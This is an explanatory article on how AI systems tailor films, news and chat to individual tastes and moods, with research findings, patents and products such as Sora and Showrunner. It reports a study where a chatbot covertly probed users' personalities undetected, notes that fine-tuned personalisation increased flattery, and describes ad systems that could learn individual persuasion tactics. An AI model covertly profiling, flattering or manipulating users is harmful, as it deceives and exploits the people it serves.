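# Personalised AI-generated content: how it is tailored to tastes and moods, and what it risks

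## What is personalised AI-generated content?

Personalised AI-generated content is text, sound, images or video that software makes for one person, using information or guesses about that person. It combines two earlier developments. Shops, newspapers and streaming services have for years tailored what they offer to each customer, mostly by choosing from existing items. Since about 2022, hundreds of millions of people have also gained access to programs that generate text, images and speech on request.

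A woman who comes home tired might ask her television for a comedy and get a ninety-minute film with her in the lead, set in the town where she grew up, and with a gentler ending than usual because she has had a bad day. Over supper she might listen to a ten-minute news summary that skips the sport, then take a Spanish lesson built around the verbs she got wrong on Tuesday. Before bed she might talk to an assistant that remembers her quarrel with her sister.

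Much of this is already possible. Since early 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT has been able to carry personal details from one conversation into later ones, as Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues noted in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024). They also describe AI tutors that adjust their tone, style and level of reasoning to the pupil. Some of this exists in news too. The German publisher BILD offers AI-voiced podcasts in different tones and languages, according to *Customisation vs Personalisation*, a guide from FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consultancy.

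Personalised AI-generated content does not yet include films made for each viewer. Google has filed a patent for "My Channel", a stream of generated shows starring the viewer, but technology companies often patent things they never build, as Koebler pointed out in *Google Wants To Make a 24/7 AI TV Channel* (2026). Disney had a deal with OpenAI's video generator Sora, but it collapsed, and months later Disney turned to fan-made shorts from TikTok, which Lang described in *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (2026). Netflix uses AI to personalise its recommendations and advertising and to give filmmakers new tools, Lazzaro reported in *How Netflix is using AI to personalize streaming* (2026). None of these uses tailors the film itself to the viewer.

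### The basic terms

Personalisation means that a system adapts what it shows or makes to one person, using information it has or infers about them. In customisation, the person directs the adaptation by saying what they want. The woman's request for a comedy is customisation, but the gentler ending is personalisation because she never mentioned her day.

FT Strategies distinguishes customisation, which the audience controls, from personalisation, which the organisation controls. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, call both of them personalisation, but separate the "self-selected" from the "pre-selected" kind. They note that the distinction is not always clear, because some people use Facebook precisely because it arranges their feed, while others have no idea that it does. Chat assistants make the distinction even less clear.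 An instruction to keep answers short is customisation when the user gives it, but it looks much more like personalisation if the assistant stores it and applies it six months later, when the user has forgotten it.

A recommender system is software that chooses which existing works to show each person. A generative system makes new text, sound, images or video on request. The text it receives before responding is called the prompt, and may include facts about the user that the user didn't type. Chat assistants are built on language models, which are generative systems that produce text by predicting what comes next.

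Kirk and colleagues express the personal part as one extra term in the mathematics. An ordinary language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A personalised model conditions on the user as well:

p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ)

Here Uᵢ stands for user i, so two people who type the same question can get different answers. In practice, the extra term might be just a line in the prompt stating that the user is a nurse, or a model that a company has trained further on one user's ratings.

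### Choosing a work and making one

A recommender system ranks the items in a catalogue, shows the top few, records clicks and viewing times, and then ranks again. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Recommendation*, see two limits to this. The catalogue may not contain what someone wants, and clicking is a poor way to explain what they want. Their example is a fan who wants a music video by a particular singer in a particular style, which would be impossible or too expensive for people to produce.

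So they propose a second loop. One module uses the user's instructions and past clicks to decide whether to generate anything. An "AI editor" alters an existing item, for instance by cutting a short video into clips on different themes for different viewers. An "AI creator" makes a new item from scratch. The result can join the catalogue and compete with human work, or it can go straight to the user if she has asked for it or has rejected the human-made items many times. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) also lists editing and creating among the opportunities that AI-generated content brings to the field. Editing covers a wide range of cases between human-made and fully generated content. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts film posters and video thumbnails among the things a platform could fit to each user, which would leave the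 film or video itself unchanged.

With full generation, the catalogue has no limit. A service with ten thousand films will eventually run out of ones that suit a viewer with unusual tastes and start offering films that only partly match. A generator can keep making new films for that viewer, though the hundredth may not be good.

A generative system can also adapt the work itself, changing its vocabulary, examples, length, political slant or plot, whereas a recommender can only choose which existing work to show. Generation can therefore introduce new errors, such as a false statement in a news summary that no editor will ever read. Wang and colleagues want generated content checked for accuracy, bias, safety, legality and privacy before it reaches the user. The privacy check is there because an item built from one person's data may be shown to someone else.

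A personalised item may also be one that nobody else ever sees. Readers of a printed newspaper know that everyone who bought it saw the same advertisements. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that the people who complain about a harmful advertisement are usually not its victims. For example, a teacher might report one that preys on teenagers' worries about their bodies, or a financial adviser might report one for a fraudulent tax scheme. Once each person sees different advertisements, the teacher never comes across the one aimed at her pupils. They call this loss of a shared view "epistemic fragmentation".

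They were writing about targeted advertising, where many people may receive the same advertisement, whereas a generated work can be made for just one person. Wang and colleagues suggest that services might delete generated items after viewing, so that no one can reuse them in an inappropriate context. That is a sensible precaution, but it would also destroy the only copy that a parent, critic or regulator could have examined. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes the risks of building generative models into recommenders, outside of chat, as under-explored.

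### From the "Daily Me" to films on order

The idea of personalised content is much older than the software that now generates it. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, described a newspaper called "The Daily Me". He thought a reader might pay the Boston Globe much more for the right ten pages than for a hundred. Elon University keeps the passages in a database of predictions.

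Negroponte imagined both choosing existing content for each reader and making new content. In one passage that Elon University quotes, the New York Times broadcasts perhaps five thousand stories, and a device in the home, in effect a recommender system, picks out a few to suit the reader's interests, habits or plans for the day. In another Elon University entry, a software agent takes in every newswire, newspaper and broadcast on the planet and composes a personal summary, a newspaper "printed in an edition of one", which is close to what a language model now does.

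He thought people would want this only some of the time. On a Sunday afternoon they might prefer "The Daily Us", full of things they never knew they were interested in. He imagined a knob, like a volume control, that would let readers turn personalisation up or down depending on their mood, and a slider that would shift stories about public affairs from left to right. Later critics, including Cass Sunstein and Eli Pariser, feared that such filtering would narrow what people see, which Pariser called the "filter bubble". The knob deserves more attention than it has had, because it lets readers customise the degree of tailoring itself.

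In 2020 Jon McCormack, of Monash University in Australia, applied the idea to cinema in *Entertainment v culture*, published in Monash Lens. He imagines a viewer who comes home from work and finds an option to design a film next to the usual recommendations. She picks the genre, director, length, rating, some plot devices and the cast from menus. The cast may include Hollywood stars, living or dead, who have licensed their digital likenesses. She can also star in the film herself, with her friends in the other parts. She clicks "Create Movie" and the film starts about five minutes later.

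The film is good, apart from some strange lines. After a while, though, the plots start to look formulaic, and she feels unfulfilled even though the system always pleases her. Some users become addicted to fantasy versions of themselves, and others cast former lovers without asking them.

McCormack also had an economic argument for expecting something like this. Streaming services exist to keep people watching, and mainly the cost of production stops them from giving each viewer exactly what she wants. That cost is why large budgets go to films for everybody and a film for forty people doesn't get made. If AI cut the cost enough, a service could make "7.6 billion individual blockbusters", one for every person then alive. He worried that people who never meet anything they dislike would lose the ability to judge, much as an unused muscle wastes away. The worry is plausible, but he supported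 it only with this analogy and gave no data.

The viewer in McCormack's story fills in a form, but the system in Google's patent filing doesn't need one. According to Koebler, a sample prompt tells the model to make the user the protagonist and to draw on a user profile and ranked lists of the user's most-watched videos and preferred genres, while an advertising server inserts commercials. McCormack's story starts with customisation and moves towards personalisation as the system learns, whereas the filing describes personalisation from the start.

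### An early map of benefits and risks

In May 2024 Kirk and colleagues set out a taxonomy of the possible benefits and risks of personalised language models. It deals with text, but most of it also applies to film or music.

| | Possible benefits | Possible risks |
|---|---|---|
| For individuals | Efficiency; usefulness; respect for the user's values; autonomy; empathy and companionship | Effort; dependency; reinforcement of biases; profiling; anthropomorphism (treating software as a person); loss of privacy |
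| For society | Inclusion and accessibility; diversity and representation; wider participation in shaping AI; higher productivity | Unequal access; polarisation; malicious use; loss of jobs; environmental costs |

The strongest case for personalisation is that it helps people whom standard models serve badly. Kirk and colleagues compare a standard model to an off-the-rack suit, which is fine for someone of average build. The model's "average" comes from a small group, because companies have typically tuned their models on ratings from fewer than a hundred people, under guidelines that a few developers wrote. When asked what a wedding looks like, one early system, WebGPT, gave priority to Western and American customs.

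A model that adapts to its user could cope better with dialects, creoles, non-native English and speech that switches between languages. It could meet the communication needs of disabled people, or adjust how a lesson proceeds for a neurodivergent pupil. It could give families who can't pay for private tuition something closer to it. It could also serve minority tastes, for McCormack's reason that work for an audience of forty has never had a budget.

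Nearly every benefit of personalised content carries a risk, often from the same feature. The more useful an assistant is, the easier it is to depend on. Users are also more likely to confide in an assistant that seems to understand them, and the company then holds what they disclose. Personalisation can include minorities whom the defaults ignore, but somebody has to correct those defaults, and that burden could fall on the minorities themselves. Poorer people might also end up with a cheap AI tutor or health adviser in place of a better human one.

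Personalisation still carries risks when a system asks people what they want. Kirk and colleagues expect more profiling and intrusion when a system silently infers a user's traits, but they expect explicit ratings to entrench the user's existing leanings more than silent inference does.

This list was compiled before much research had been done. The paper calls it an "early perspective" and does not rank the entries by likelihood or severity. Many entries are based on analogies with social media, search engines and recommender systems, which may not hold for software that writes its own material. Researchers have since run experiments on several of them, including learning, dependence, flattery and persuasion, and not all the results match what the analogies suggested.

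### Does it serve, steer or divide?

Researchers can test whether tailoring serves people by giving some people tailored content and others the ordinary version, then comparing what they learn, finish or enjoy. Enjoyment alone is not enough evidence. Kirk and colleagues explicitly do not assume that a model fitted to someone's preferences produces results that person would endorse on reflection.

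To find out whether tailored content steers people, researchers have to measure changes in what people believe, buy or vote for, and ask whose purpose those changes serve. Some steering is welcome, such as a reminder that gets someone to the dentist, but people disagree about where it becomes manipulation.

Studying users one at a time can't show whether personalised content divides them. Each may be happy with her own film, and any loss would be in what they no longer have in common.

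A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the others. A good mathematics tutor might teach thirty pupils the same theorem in thirty different ways, which serves them and doesn't divide them. An advertiser might use a million different messages to persuade a million people to buy the same car, and they would then have more in common than before.

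## How does a system tailor content to one person's tastes and mood?

Tailoring runs in a loop. A system collects signals about a person, condenses them into a user profile, and uses the profile to choose or generate content. It then records how the person reacts, usually without asking their opinion, and updates the profile.

### Signals and the user profile

Ann, an imaginary viewer, uses a streaming service that can generate films. She has stated some of her tastes by ticking "thrillers" and giving a film four stars. She has revealed others through her behaviour, by giving up on a romance after ten minutes and rarely starting anything long on a weekday. From all this the service can infer things she never mentioned, perhaps that she has a small child.

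In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people in 52 countries how acceptable they found six ways to personalise an AI model. Methods that relied on people's explicit judgements or stated preferences averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that inferred preferences silently averaged about 52. People rated the use of bodily responses and psychological traits lowest.

A system can infer a lot about a person without asking. In the most extreme case that *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one conversation, including demographic, economic and clinical ones, so removing names from such a conversation would not make it private.

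Personality is harder to infer. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people in the United States send 15 messages each to a GPT-4 chatbot and then fill in a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-4 then estimated the same traits from the transcripts. When the researchers had told the chatbot to probe covertly for personality, the estimates correlated with the questionnaire at 0.44 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation was 0.22 when the chatbot was only getting to know people, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

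Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that one measure accounts for. Covert probing therefore captured about a fifth of the differences between people, while ordinary assistance captured only one to two per cent. However, regular users send far more than 15 messages, and *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* points to better results from longer conversations. More worryingly, people rated the probing chatbot as no less pleasant or natural than the one that was just getting acquainted, so they would have had little reason to suspect anything.

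Some errors are also systematic. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, two versions of ChatGPT overestimated neuroticism and underestimated conscientiousness and agreeableness. A service that relied on such estimates would treat many fairly calm people as anxious.

A person's profile may be a list of numbers or a few paragraphs of prose. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that used a survey profile and a running memory. For one group of participants, a language model turned answers to a long questionnaire into a written description. A score of four out of five, for example, became "often stays on task". For another group, the model summarised their conversations so far at the end of each day and added the summary to the next day's prompt.

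Commercial assistants mostly store information about users without being asked to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from users who donated their data. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure when making career decisions. Most entries (84%) were based directly on what the user had written.

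Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar pattern among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where ChatGPT had created over 95% of memory entries without being asked. Both teams identified requests by searching for words like "remember", so they may have missed some indirect ones, but hardly enough to change the overall pattern. Zaman and Hoque also found that the memory feature recorded passing symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits. If someone mentions a few nights of bad sleep, the system could list insomnia in their profile and keep offering soothing bedtime stories for months.

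### Four ways to use what the system knows

The simplest method is to put facts about the user in the prompt. Ann's prompt might include a line that she likes slow thrillers and dislikes gore. This needs no training, and she can read and correct the line. But the model has to process the text again with every request, and a long history has to be condensed into a short summary. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that prompts can guide a model's surface behaviour but do not easily change how it reasons.

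A correct fact about the user in the prompt may also have little effect. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two AI judges scored how well chat systems adapted to different personalities, on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores rose by 2.7 points for extraverted users but by at most 0.35 for introverted or emotionally stable users, even when the prompt stated the trait. One judge already rated the default style fairly well for emotionally stable users, which may explain part of the gap.

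Retrieval also works through the prompt, but the system selects what goes into it. It stores past conversations, or notes on them, and searches them when a new request arrives. If Ann asks for a film to watch with her mother, the system might find a chat from March where she mentioned that her mother hates subtitles. Retrieval lets the system draw on years of material without putting it all in the prompt. But the company has to keep a large store of private conversations, and the search may miss the useful passage or return an outdated one.

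OpenAI's *Dreaming* lists outdated and incorrect memories among the reasons for the 2026 upgrade to ChatGPT's memory. In OpenAI's example, a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday becomes wrong once that date has passed. A background process now combines information from many chats and tries to keep it current. Users can read and edit a summary of what the system has stored and see which memories shaped an answer, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. The two audits of ChatGPT's memory looked at the older system of saved entries, so their figures may not hold for the new one.

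Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here on one person's choices. This changes the numbers inside the model, so the prompt can stay short. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a separate model for every user would be very expensive and would typically need thousands of examples from each. Developers therefore share most of the model between users and train only a small personal part. The user can't read that part as they could read a sentence in a prompt. It may also leak, because attackers can sometimes extract training information from a model's outputs, as the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *Personalised AI*.

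The *PRISM-X* experiment compared fine-tuning with prompting. People who had rated AI responses two years earlier returned to chat with four models without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another had facts about the participant in its prompt. A third was fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. The fourth had the same fine-tuning plus ten "soft tokens" for each participant, which are strings of numbers that work like extra words in the prompt but are learned from that person's own ratings.

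After seeing one response from each model, participants chose the individually fine-tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the ordinary one 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%. When they rated whole conversations out of 100, the individual model scored 5.8 points above the ordinary one, the pooled model 4.3 above it and the prompted model 3.6 below it.

Users preferred fine-tuned personalisation to prompt-based personalisation, but most of the gain came from learning what people in general like. Learning individual tastes added only about 1.5 points. The prompted model also gave shorter answers, and people tended to choose longer ones. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. They used small open models and fairly basic prompts, and they expect prompting to work better in the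 strongest systems. The result is a good reason to test fine-tuning on those systems, but it doesn't show that commercial assistants are using the wrong method.

Reducing computation may matter as much as quality. The ten soft tokens replaced prompts of 175 to 581 ordinary tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a model processes. However, fine-tuning made the models more flattering, a problem that researchers have studied separately.

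### Scoring films with a personal reward model

The remaining method uses a reward model, a program that predicts how much someone will like an item. The generator produces several candidates, the reward model scores them for that person, and the system shows the best. The simplest personal version multiplies each feature of an item by the weight that the user gives it, and adds up the results:

r = w · f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

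Here f lists the item's features and w the user's weights. The difference between two scores then gives the chance that the user prefers X to Y, through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Shenfeld and colleagues use this formula, as do Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

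Suppose films have just two features, suspense and comfort. Film X is a thriller with features (0.9, 0.2), and film Y is a gentle comedy with features (0.3, 0.8). Ann's weights are (1.5, 0.5), so her score for X is 1.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.45. Another viewer, Ben, has weights (0.2, 1.6).

| | Weights (suspense, comfort) | r(X) | r(Y) | Chance of preferring X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
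| Ben | (0.2, 1.6) | 0.50 | 1.34 | 0.30 |
| Average of the two | (0.85, 1.05) | 0.975 | 1.095 | 0.47 |
| Ann in a low mood | (1.5, 2.0) | 1.75 | 2.05 | 0.43 |

A model that uses the average weights gives both of them Y. That suits Ben, but Ann would probably have chosen the thriller. Barreto and colleagues make the same point with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. If the system always gives the majority's answer, 49% are unhappy every time. If it picks answers in proportion to their popularity, everyone is unhappy roughly half the time.

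Ann couldn't state her weights, so the system infers them from her choices between pairs of items. It uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the weights that best fit those choices. The features can also be learned from data. Barreto and colleagues first learned a set of features from many raters' choices, then kept them fixed and fitted only the new user's weights, which worked well with about 30 comparisons. With ten, the model predicted about 70% of new users' choices correctly, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance.

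Those users were simulations with odd tastes, such as a liking for adverbs, and real people's tastes might be easier for a language model to guess. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their version on real people. Users answer 10 to 20 questions, each chosen to reduce the system's uncertainty about their weights. People preferred the resulting responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

A personal reward model takes some effort from the user at the start and some computing power from the company each time it is used. Barreto and colleagues scored up to 40 candidate answers for each prompt. This is practical for a paragraph of text, but few services would generate 40 feature films to show a user one. Reward models also make mistakes, and Gârbacea notes that a generator trained against one can learn to exploit those mistakes, producing work that scores well without satisfying anybody.

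### Reading a mood

The last row of the table shows how mood can change which film suits Ann best. After a bad day, her weight for comfort rises from 0.5 to 2.0, and her best film changes from X to Y. Of these two films, X scores higher as long as her weight for comfort stays below her weight for suspense, which is 1.5. A wrong guess about her mood could be enough to give her the wrong film.

Tastes can be quite stable. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that the preferences for AI behaviour they had written down two years earlier still described them. But stress and urgency can change what someone wants within an hour. According to Gârbacea, the key difficulty for adaptive systems is telling these passing changes from lasting ones. If the service records Ann's preference for gentle comedies on a bad day as a permanent taste, it will keep offering them after she has recovered.

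A system can look for signs of a person's mood in their writing, voice, face and body. A language model can pick up on word choice, punctuation and the length of replies. Voice software measures pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, and facial software tracks movements around the eyes and mouth. Watches and other wearables record heart rate, and some also record sweat or skin temperature.

Each of these signals has several possible causes. A one-word reply may come from someone who is angry or carrying shopping. People raise their voices when they are excited or when there is background noise. They smile out of politeness and frown when they concentrate. A fast pulse can come from fear, delight, caffeine or climbing stairs.

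About 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* (2025), and many of these watches display a stress score. *Associations between ecological momentary assessment and passive sensor data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared readings from one Garmin model with the reports of 781 students, who recorded how they felt four times a day over three months. According to Leiden University's summary, the watch's stress score had no meaningful correlation with the stress the students reported, and in a quarter of cases it pointed the opposite way.

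Other studies gave more support to the sensors, though not always to the stress score. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that plain heart rate was related to self-reported stress, while Garmin's stress score added little. One study in the review *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* linked a high Garmin stress score to energetic good moods, but found no link to agitated bad ones. A service that relied on the score might therefore offer a soothing film to someone who is energetic and in a good mood.

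*Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring*, another review, includes studies with much better results, which detected stress with 94 to 100% accuracy but had only about 30 participants each. In one, students wore heart and brain sensors while solving Sudoku puzzles for 45 minutes in noisy, monitored or comforting surroundings. Telling three arranged situations apart is much easier than working out why someone's pulse rose in everyday life.

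Even a correct reading of Ann's mood would not show what she wants to watch. Some people who feel low want a gentle comedy, and others want a film that makes them cry. The service could ask her, which would take a few seconds and replace a doubtful inference with customisation.

### When the system measures the wrong thing

After Ann has watched her film, the service needs a measure of how well the film did. The formula works with any measure, but weights calculated from Ann's own choices describe what she prefers, while weights calculated from which film she watched for longer describe what keeps her watching. Suppose that a series with a cliffhanger every ten minutes keeps her up until two in the morning, and that she later regrets it. The service records four hours of viewing but not her regret, so it raises her weight for suspense and generates more cliffhangers.

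People's behaviour can differ a lot from their stated preferences. *PRISM-X* recorded which of four models people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched people's explicit top choice only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Ratings and the amount people would pay for a subscription agreed 72% of the time.

Asking people doesn't entirely solve the problem, because straight after a conversation they can rate it highly just because it flattered them. A service could ask Ann a week later whether she was glad she had watched the film. Her answer would better show whether she was satisfied on reflection, but such answers would be few and slow to arrive, whereas the service can record viewing time every second without asking anyone. The system might also improve its figures by changing what Ann likes, which raises harder questions about manipulation.

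Advertising has a different goal. *NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating video advertisements for each viewer and revising them in response to reactions, with the stated aim of maximising "advertising utility". One AI agent plans the advertisement from a profile that may include the viewer's interests, "implicit needs" and sensitivity to price. Another makes the video, and a third checks it for quality, safety and privacy. A fourth decides what to change using viewing time and "conversions", such as purchases, but not the viewer's later satisfaction.

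In one example, a viewer swipes away early, so the next advertisement is faster and more informative. In another, a series of advertisements for an espresso machine first shows someone rushing out on a weekday without time for coffee, then a cosy routine at home, then a weekend brunch, and ends with a stronger push to buy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a system that adapts this way could learn which strategies work best on each person, and that this could become undue influence.

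NextAds is still a proposal and has been tested only on a small scale. The researchers generated advertisements for 100 user histories from existing datasets, and an AI judge scored the results out of ten. For advertisements inserted into a video the user was watching, personalisation raised the score for matching the user's interests from 2.2 for a generic version to 8.3. It lowered the score for diversity among one user's advertisements from 9.6 to 2.8. The tests did not measure whether real viewers watched for longer or bought more.

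The fall in diversity affects the system as well as the viewer, because the system learns only from reactions to what it has shown. If it shows Ann only gentle comedies, her profile will contain no evidence that she would have enjoyed a thriller. Xu and colleagues suggest adding some controlled randomness, so that viewers see unfamiliar styles and the system can find the limits of their tastes. The system would then occasionally show Ann a thriller, even after a bad day.

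## Are films, songs and news articles already made for one person?

No streaming company yet sells a service like Ann's, which generates full-length films for a single viewer. Several companies have built parts of the technology, and Google has applied to patent a complete system. But anyone with a phone can already order a song about their dog or a news podcast on subjects they choose.

### Google's plan for a channel of one's own

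In May 2025, Google filed a patent application titled "Creating a Channel of Video Experiences Tailored to a User" (US20260370899A1), which became public on 19 November 2026. Patentlyze, a site that tracks patents, passed it to Koebler, who reported on it for the news site 404 Media.

In *Google wants to turn you into the star*, Chowdhury (2026) reports that the proposed "My Channel" could use the titles and genres a person watches, how long they watch, and their age group, location and device language. It could also use the day of the week. In *Google’s Insane TV Patent Filing*, Barmack (2026) quotes an example of a user who watches adult movies on Saturday nights and kid movies on Friday nights. This is a crude way to guess what someone is in the mood for, but it needs only a clock and a viewing history, and it avoids the problems of reading a pulse.

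The system then turns these data into a prompt for a video model. In the sample prompt that Koebler quotes, the model has to keep to a style and format drawn from the user's preferences but customise the narrative. One drawing shows "John's Channel", which offers John two comedies, a thriller and some science fiction. In another example, a cricket fan keeps watching clips of one player, and the system could show him cheering for India in the stands or meeting that player.

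The viewer does not have to appear. If he does, the system could build his double from photos and videos, and his voice from commands he has spoken to his television's assistant through the remote control, a phone or a smart speaker. A server would store those recordings under his name and later use them to synthesise a character's voice. Ion (2026), in *Google’s bizarre TV patent filing could make you the star*, objects that asking a television to change channel and agreeing to have one's voice recreated are separate decisions. The filing mentions possible controls over what data the system collects and how it uses that data, but Chowdhury thinks it does not make clear how Google would separate voice data from ordinary TV commands.

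The channel would have only one viewer and would show him stories about himself. He could ask for a video at any time, which would be customisation, but the system could also produce videos weekly or monthly without a request. A component called an "advertising stitcher" would insert commercials into each video before it plays.

My Channel is not a product, and Google has announced no plan to launch it. A patent examiner has issued a final rejection because, Barmack reports, the claims merely combined ideas from earlier patents on AI-customised video, personalised recommendations and the insertion of advertisements. Despite the rejection's name, Google can still amend the claims or appeal until March 2027. The examiner was not ruling on whether My Channel would work, but the reasoning suggests that the idea is less unusual than the headlines implied, since other inventors had already described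 its parts.

The filing is weak evidence of what viewers will get, though it is decent evidence of what some Google employees thought worth describing in 2025. Koebler thinks many AI companies are clearly trying to build such a system. *Google Patented a 24/7 A.I. Video Stream* (Heer, 2026) is more dismissive. Heer counts over 300 Google patents published in 2026 and says companies file them for reasons that range from real commitment to employees' bonuses. He also asks why anyone at Google believes that YouTube lacks niche material.

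Google's released products are more modest. In April, *Enjoy new ways to create, search and stream on Google TV* (DelGaudio and Chaula, 2026) announced an update that gave Google TV AI tools for making playful images and videos. Google Photos can turn selected pictures into short videos. YouTube has begun to offer some American users a "Custom Feed", according to heise online's article *YouTube*. Users type what they want to see, and the homepage fills with matching videos. All of those videos already exist, so the feature is a recommender system that takes typed requests.

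### Showrunner and other video to order

Some companies sell or give away video that adapts to the individual viewer. Major League Baseball's app has a feature called My Daily Story, which makes personalised highlight videos for fans. Day and Kepple (2025) present it as a success in *Tuning in with AI*, but they work for Google Cloud, which supplies the league. Highlights are easy to personalise because the game already provides the plot and the pictures, so the system mainly has to choose the moments a particular fan cares about.

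Showrunner, from the San Francisco company Fable, also makes the pictures. A user types a short description of what should happen, and the platform generates an animated scene with voices and dialogue. It can keep characters consistent between scenes and build episodes of up to 22 minutes, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Invests in Fable, Company Behind ‘Netflix of AI’ Streaming Platform*. Amazon took a stake of undisclosed size in Fable in July 2025, on the day Showrunner opened to the public. Users can write themselves into the first show, *Exit Valley*, a satire about technology executives set in "Sim Francisco".

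Fable's service was open to the public only in a limited sense. BGR's *The 'Netflix Of AI' Claims To Let You Create And Stream* described it as still in alpha testing, with sign-ups through a channel on the chat platform Discord. Fable planned to charge creators $10 to $20 a month for credits that would pay for hundreds of scenes. The Discord channel had almost 18,000 users, and an earlier closed test had 10,000. Those numbers are small next to the 80 million views that Fable claimed for its earlier AI-made episodes of *South Park*, which it produced without the show's creators. People were evidently willing to look at a free AI *South Park*, but the views are a poor guide to how many want to make their own.

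Showrunner also differs from My Channel because the user supplies the idea, which makes it customisation. She can then publish the result for others. USC's article *Showrunner* compares it to fan fiction and interactive story games. Fable's chief executive, Edward Saatchi, has said that "maybe nobody wants this and it won't work".

Larger studios have so far discussed personalised content more than they have released it. In November 2025 Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, hinted that Disney+ subscribers might one day make their own content with Disney's characters, as Michigan Public (2025) reported, but he made no formal announcement. Disney then agreed to license characters including Mickey Mouse and Cinderella for use on OpenAI's Sora, but that plan ended when Sora closed.

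### What happened to Sora

OpenAI launched the Sora app at the end of September 2025. Users typed a description, got back a short clip with sound, and could post it to a scrolling feed. They could also record their own face and voice to appear in clips made by themselves or by people they approved. The public could therefore star in generated videos more than a year before Google's filing on the idea came out.

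Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, announced that the app had been downloaded a million times in under five days, even though new users needed an invitation. Appfigures estimated that monthly downloads later fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.2 million in January. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora and wind down the partnership with Disney, under which Disney was also to have taken a $1 billion stake in OpenAI.

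OpenAI said it dropped Sora to simplify its range of products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). That doesn't explain why it chose Sora over other products. Cost is one likely reason. Peebles had called the app's economics "completely unsustainable" within a month of the launch, and Appfigures estimated that users spent only about $367,000 in the app in January.

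Moderation was also a burden for OpenAI. In October 2025 it stopped users from generating clips of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained that some were disrespectful, and it promised copyright owners more control after users filled the feed with well-known characters.

The third explanation is that people lost interest. The download figures fit this, but they count only new installations, which usually drop after a much-publicised launch. They don't show how many existing users stayed. Cost and fading interest also make each other worse, because a company may accept an expensive product while it is growing, and Sora's growth had slowed sharply by January.

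Sora is at best an indirect test of whether people want private films. Its users mostly scrolled through short clips that strangers had made for a shared feed. Someone could be bored by those and still enjoy a ninety-minute mystery set in her home town. People who enjoyed Sora might also be disappointed by a private film, because much of the fun of putting oneself in a silly clip is sending it to friends, and a film that nobody else will see doesn't offer that.

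### News in the form each reader wants

Publishers use the phrase "liquid content" for news that software can adapt into different forms. A reporter establishes the facts once, and the software then gives one reader three bullet points, another a long explanation that assumes no background, and a third an audio version in Portuguese to listen to while driving. The facts are meant to stay the same, which makes this a milder kind of tailoring than choosing a different ending for a film, but shortening a story still involves deciding which facts to leave out.

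Several products work this way, including BILD's podcasts. The news app Particle, which former Twitter engineers launched in 2024, offers the same story in several styles, including one for a five-year-old. In August 2026 Google announced audio briefings that users can customise and a way to save preferred news sources (Loew, 2026, *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News*). Instagram's founders built Artifact, an app that could rewrite a summary in several styles, but announced in January 2024 that they would close it because they thought the market was too small.

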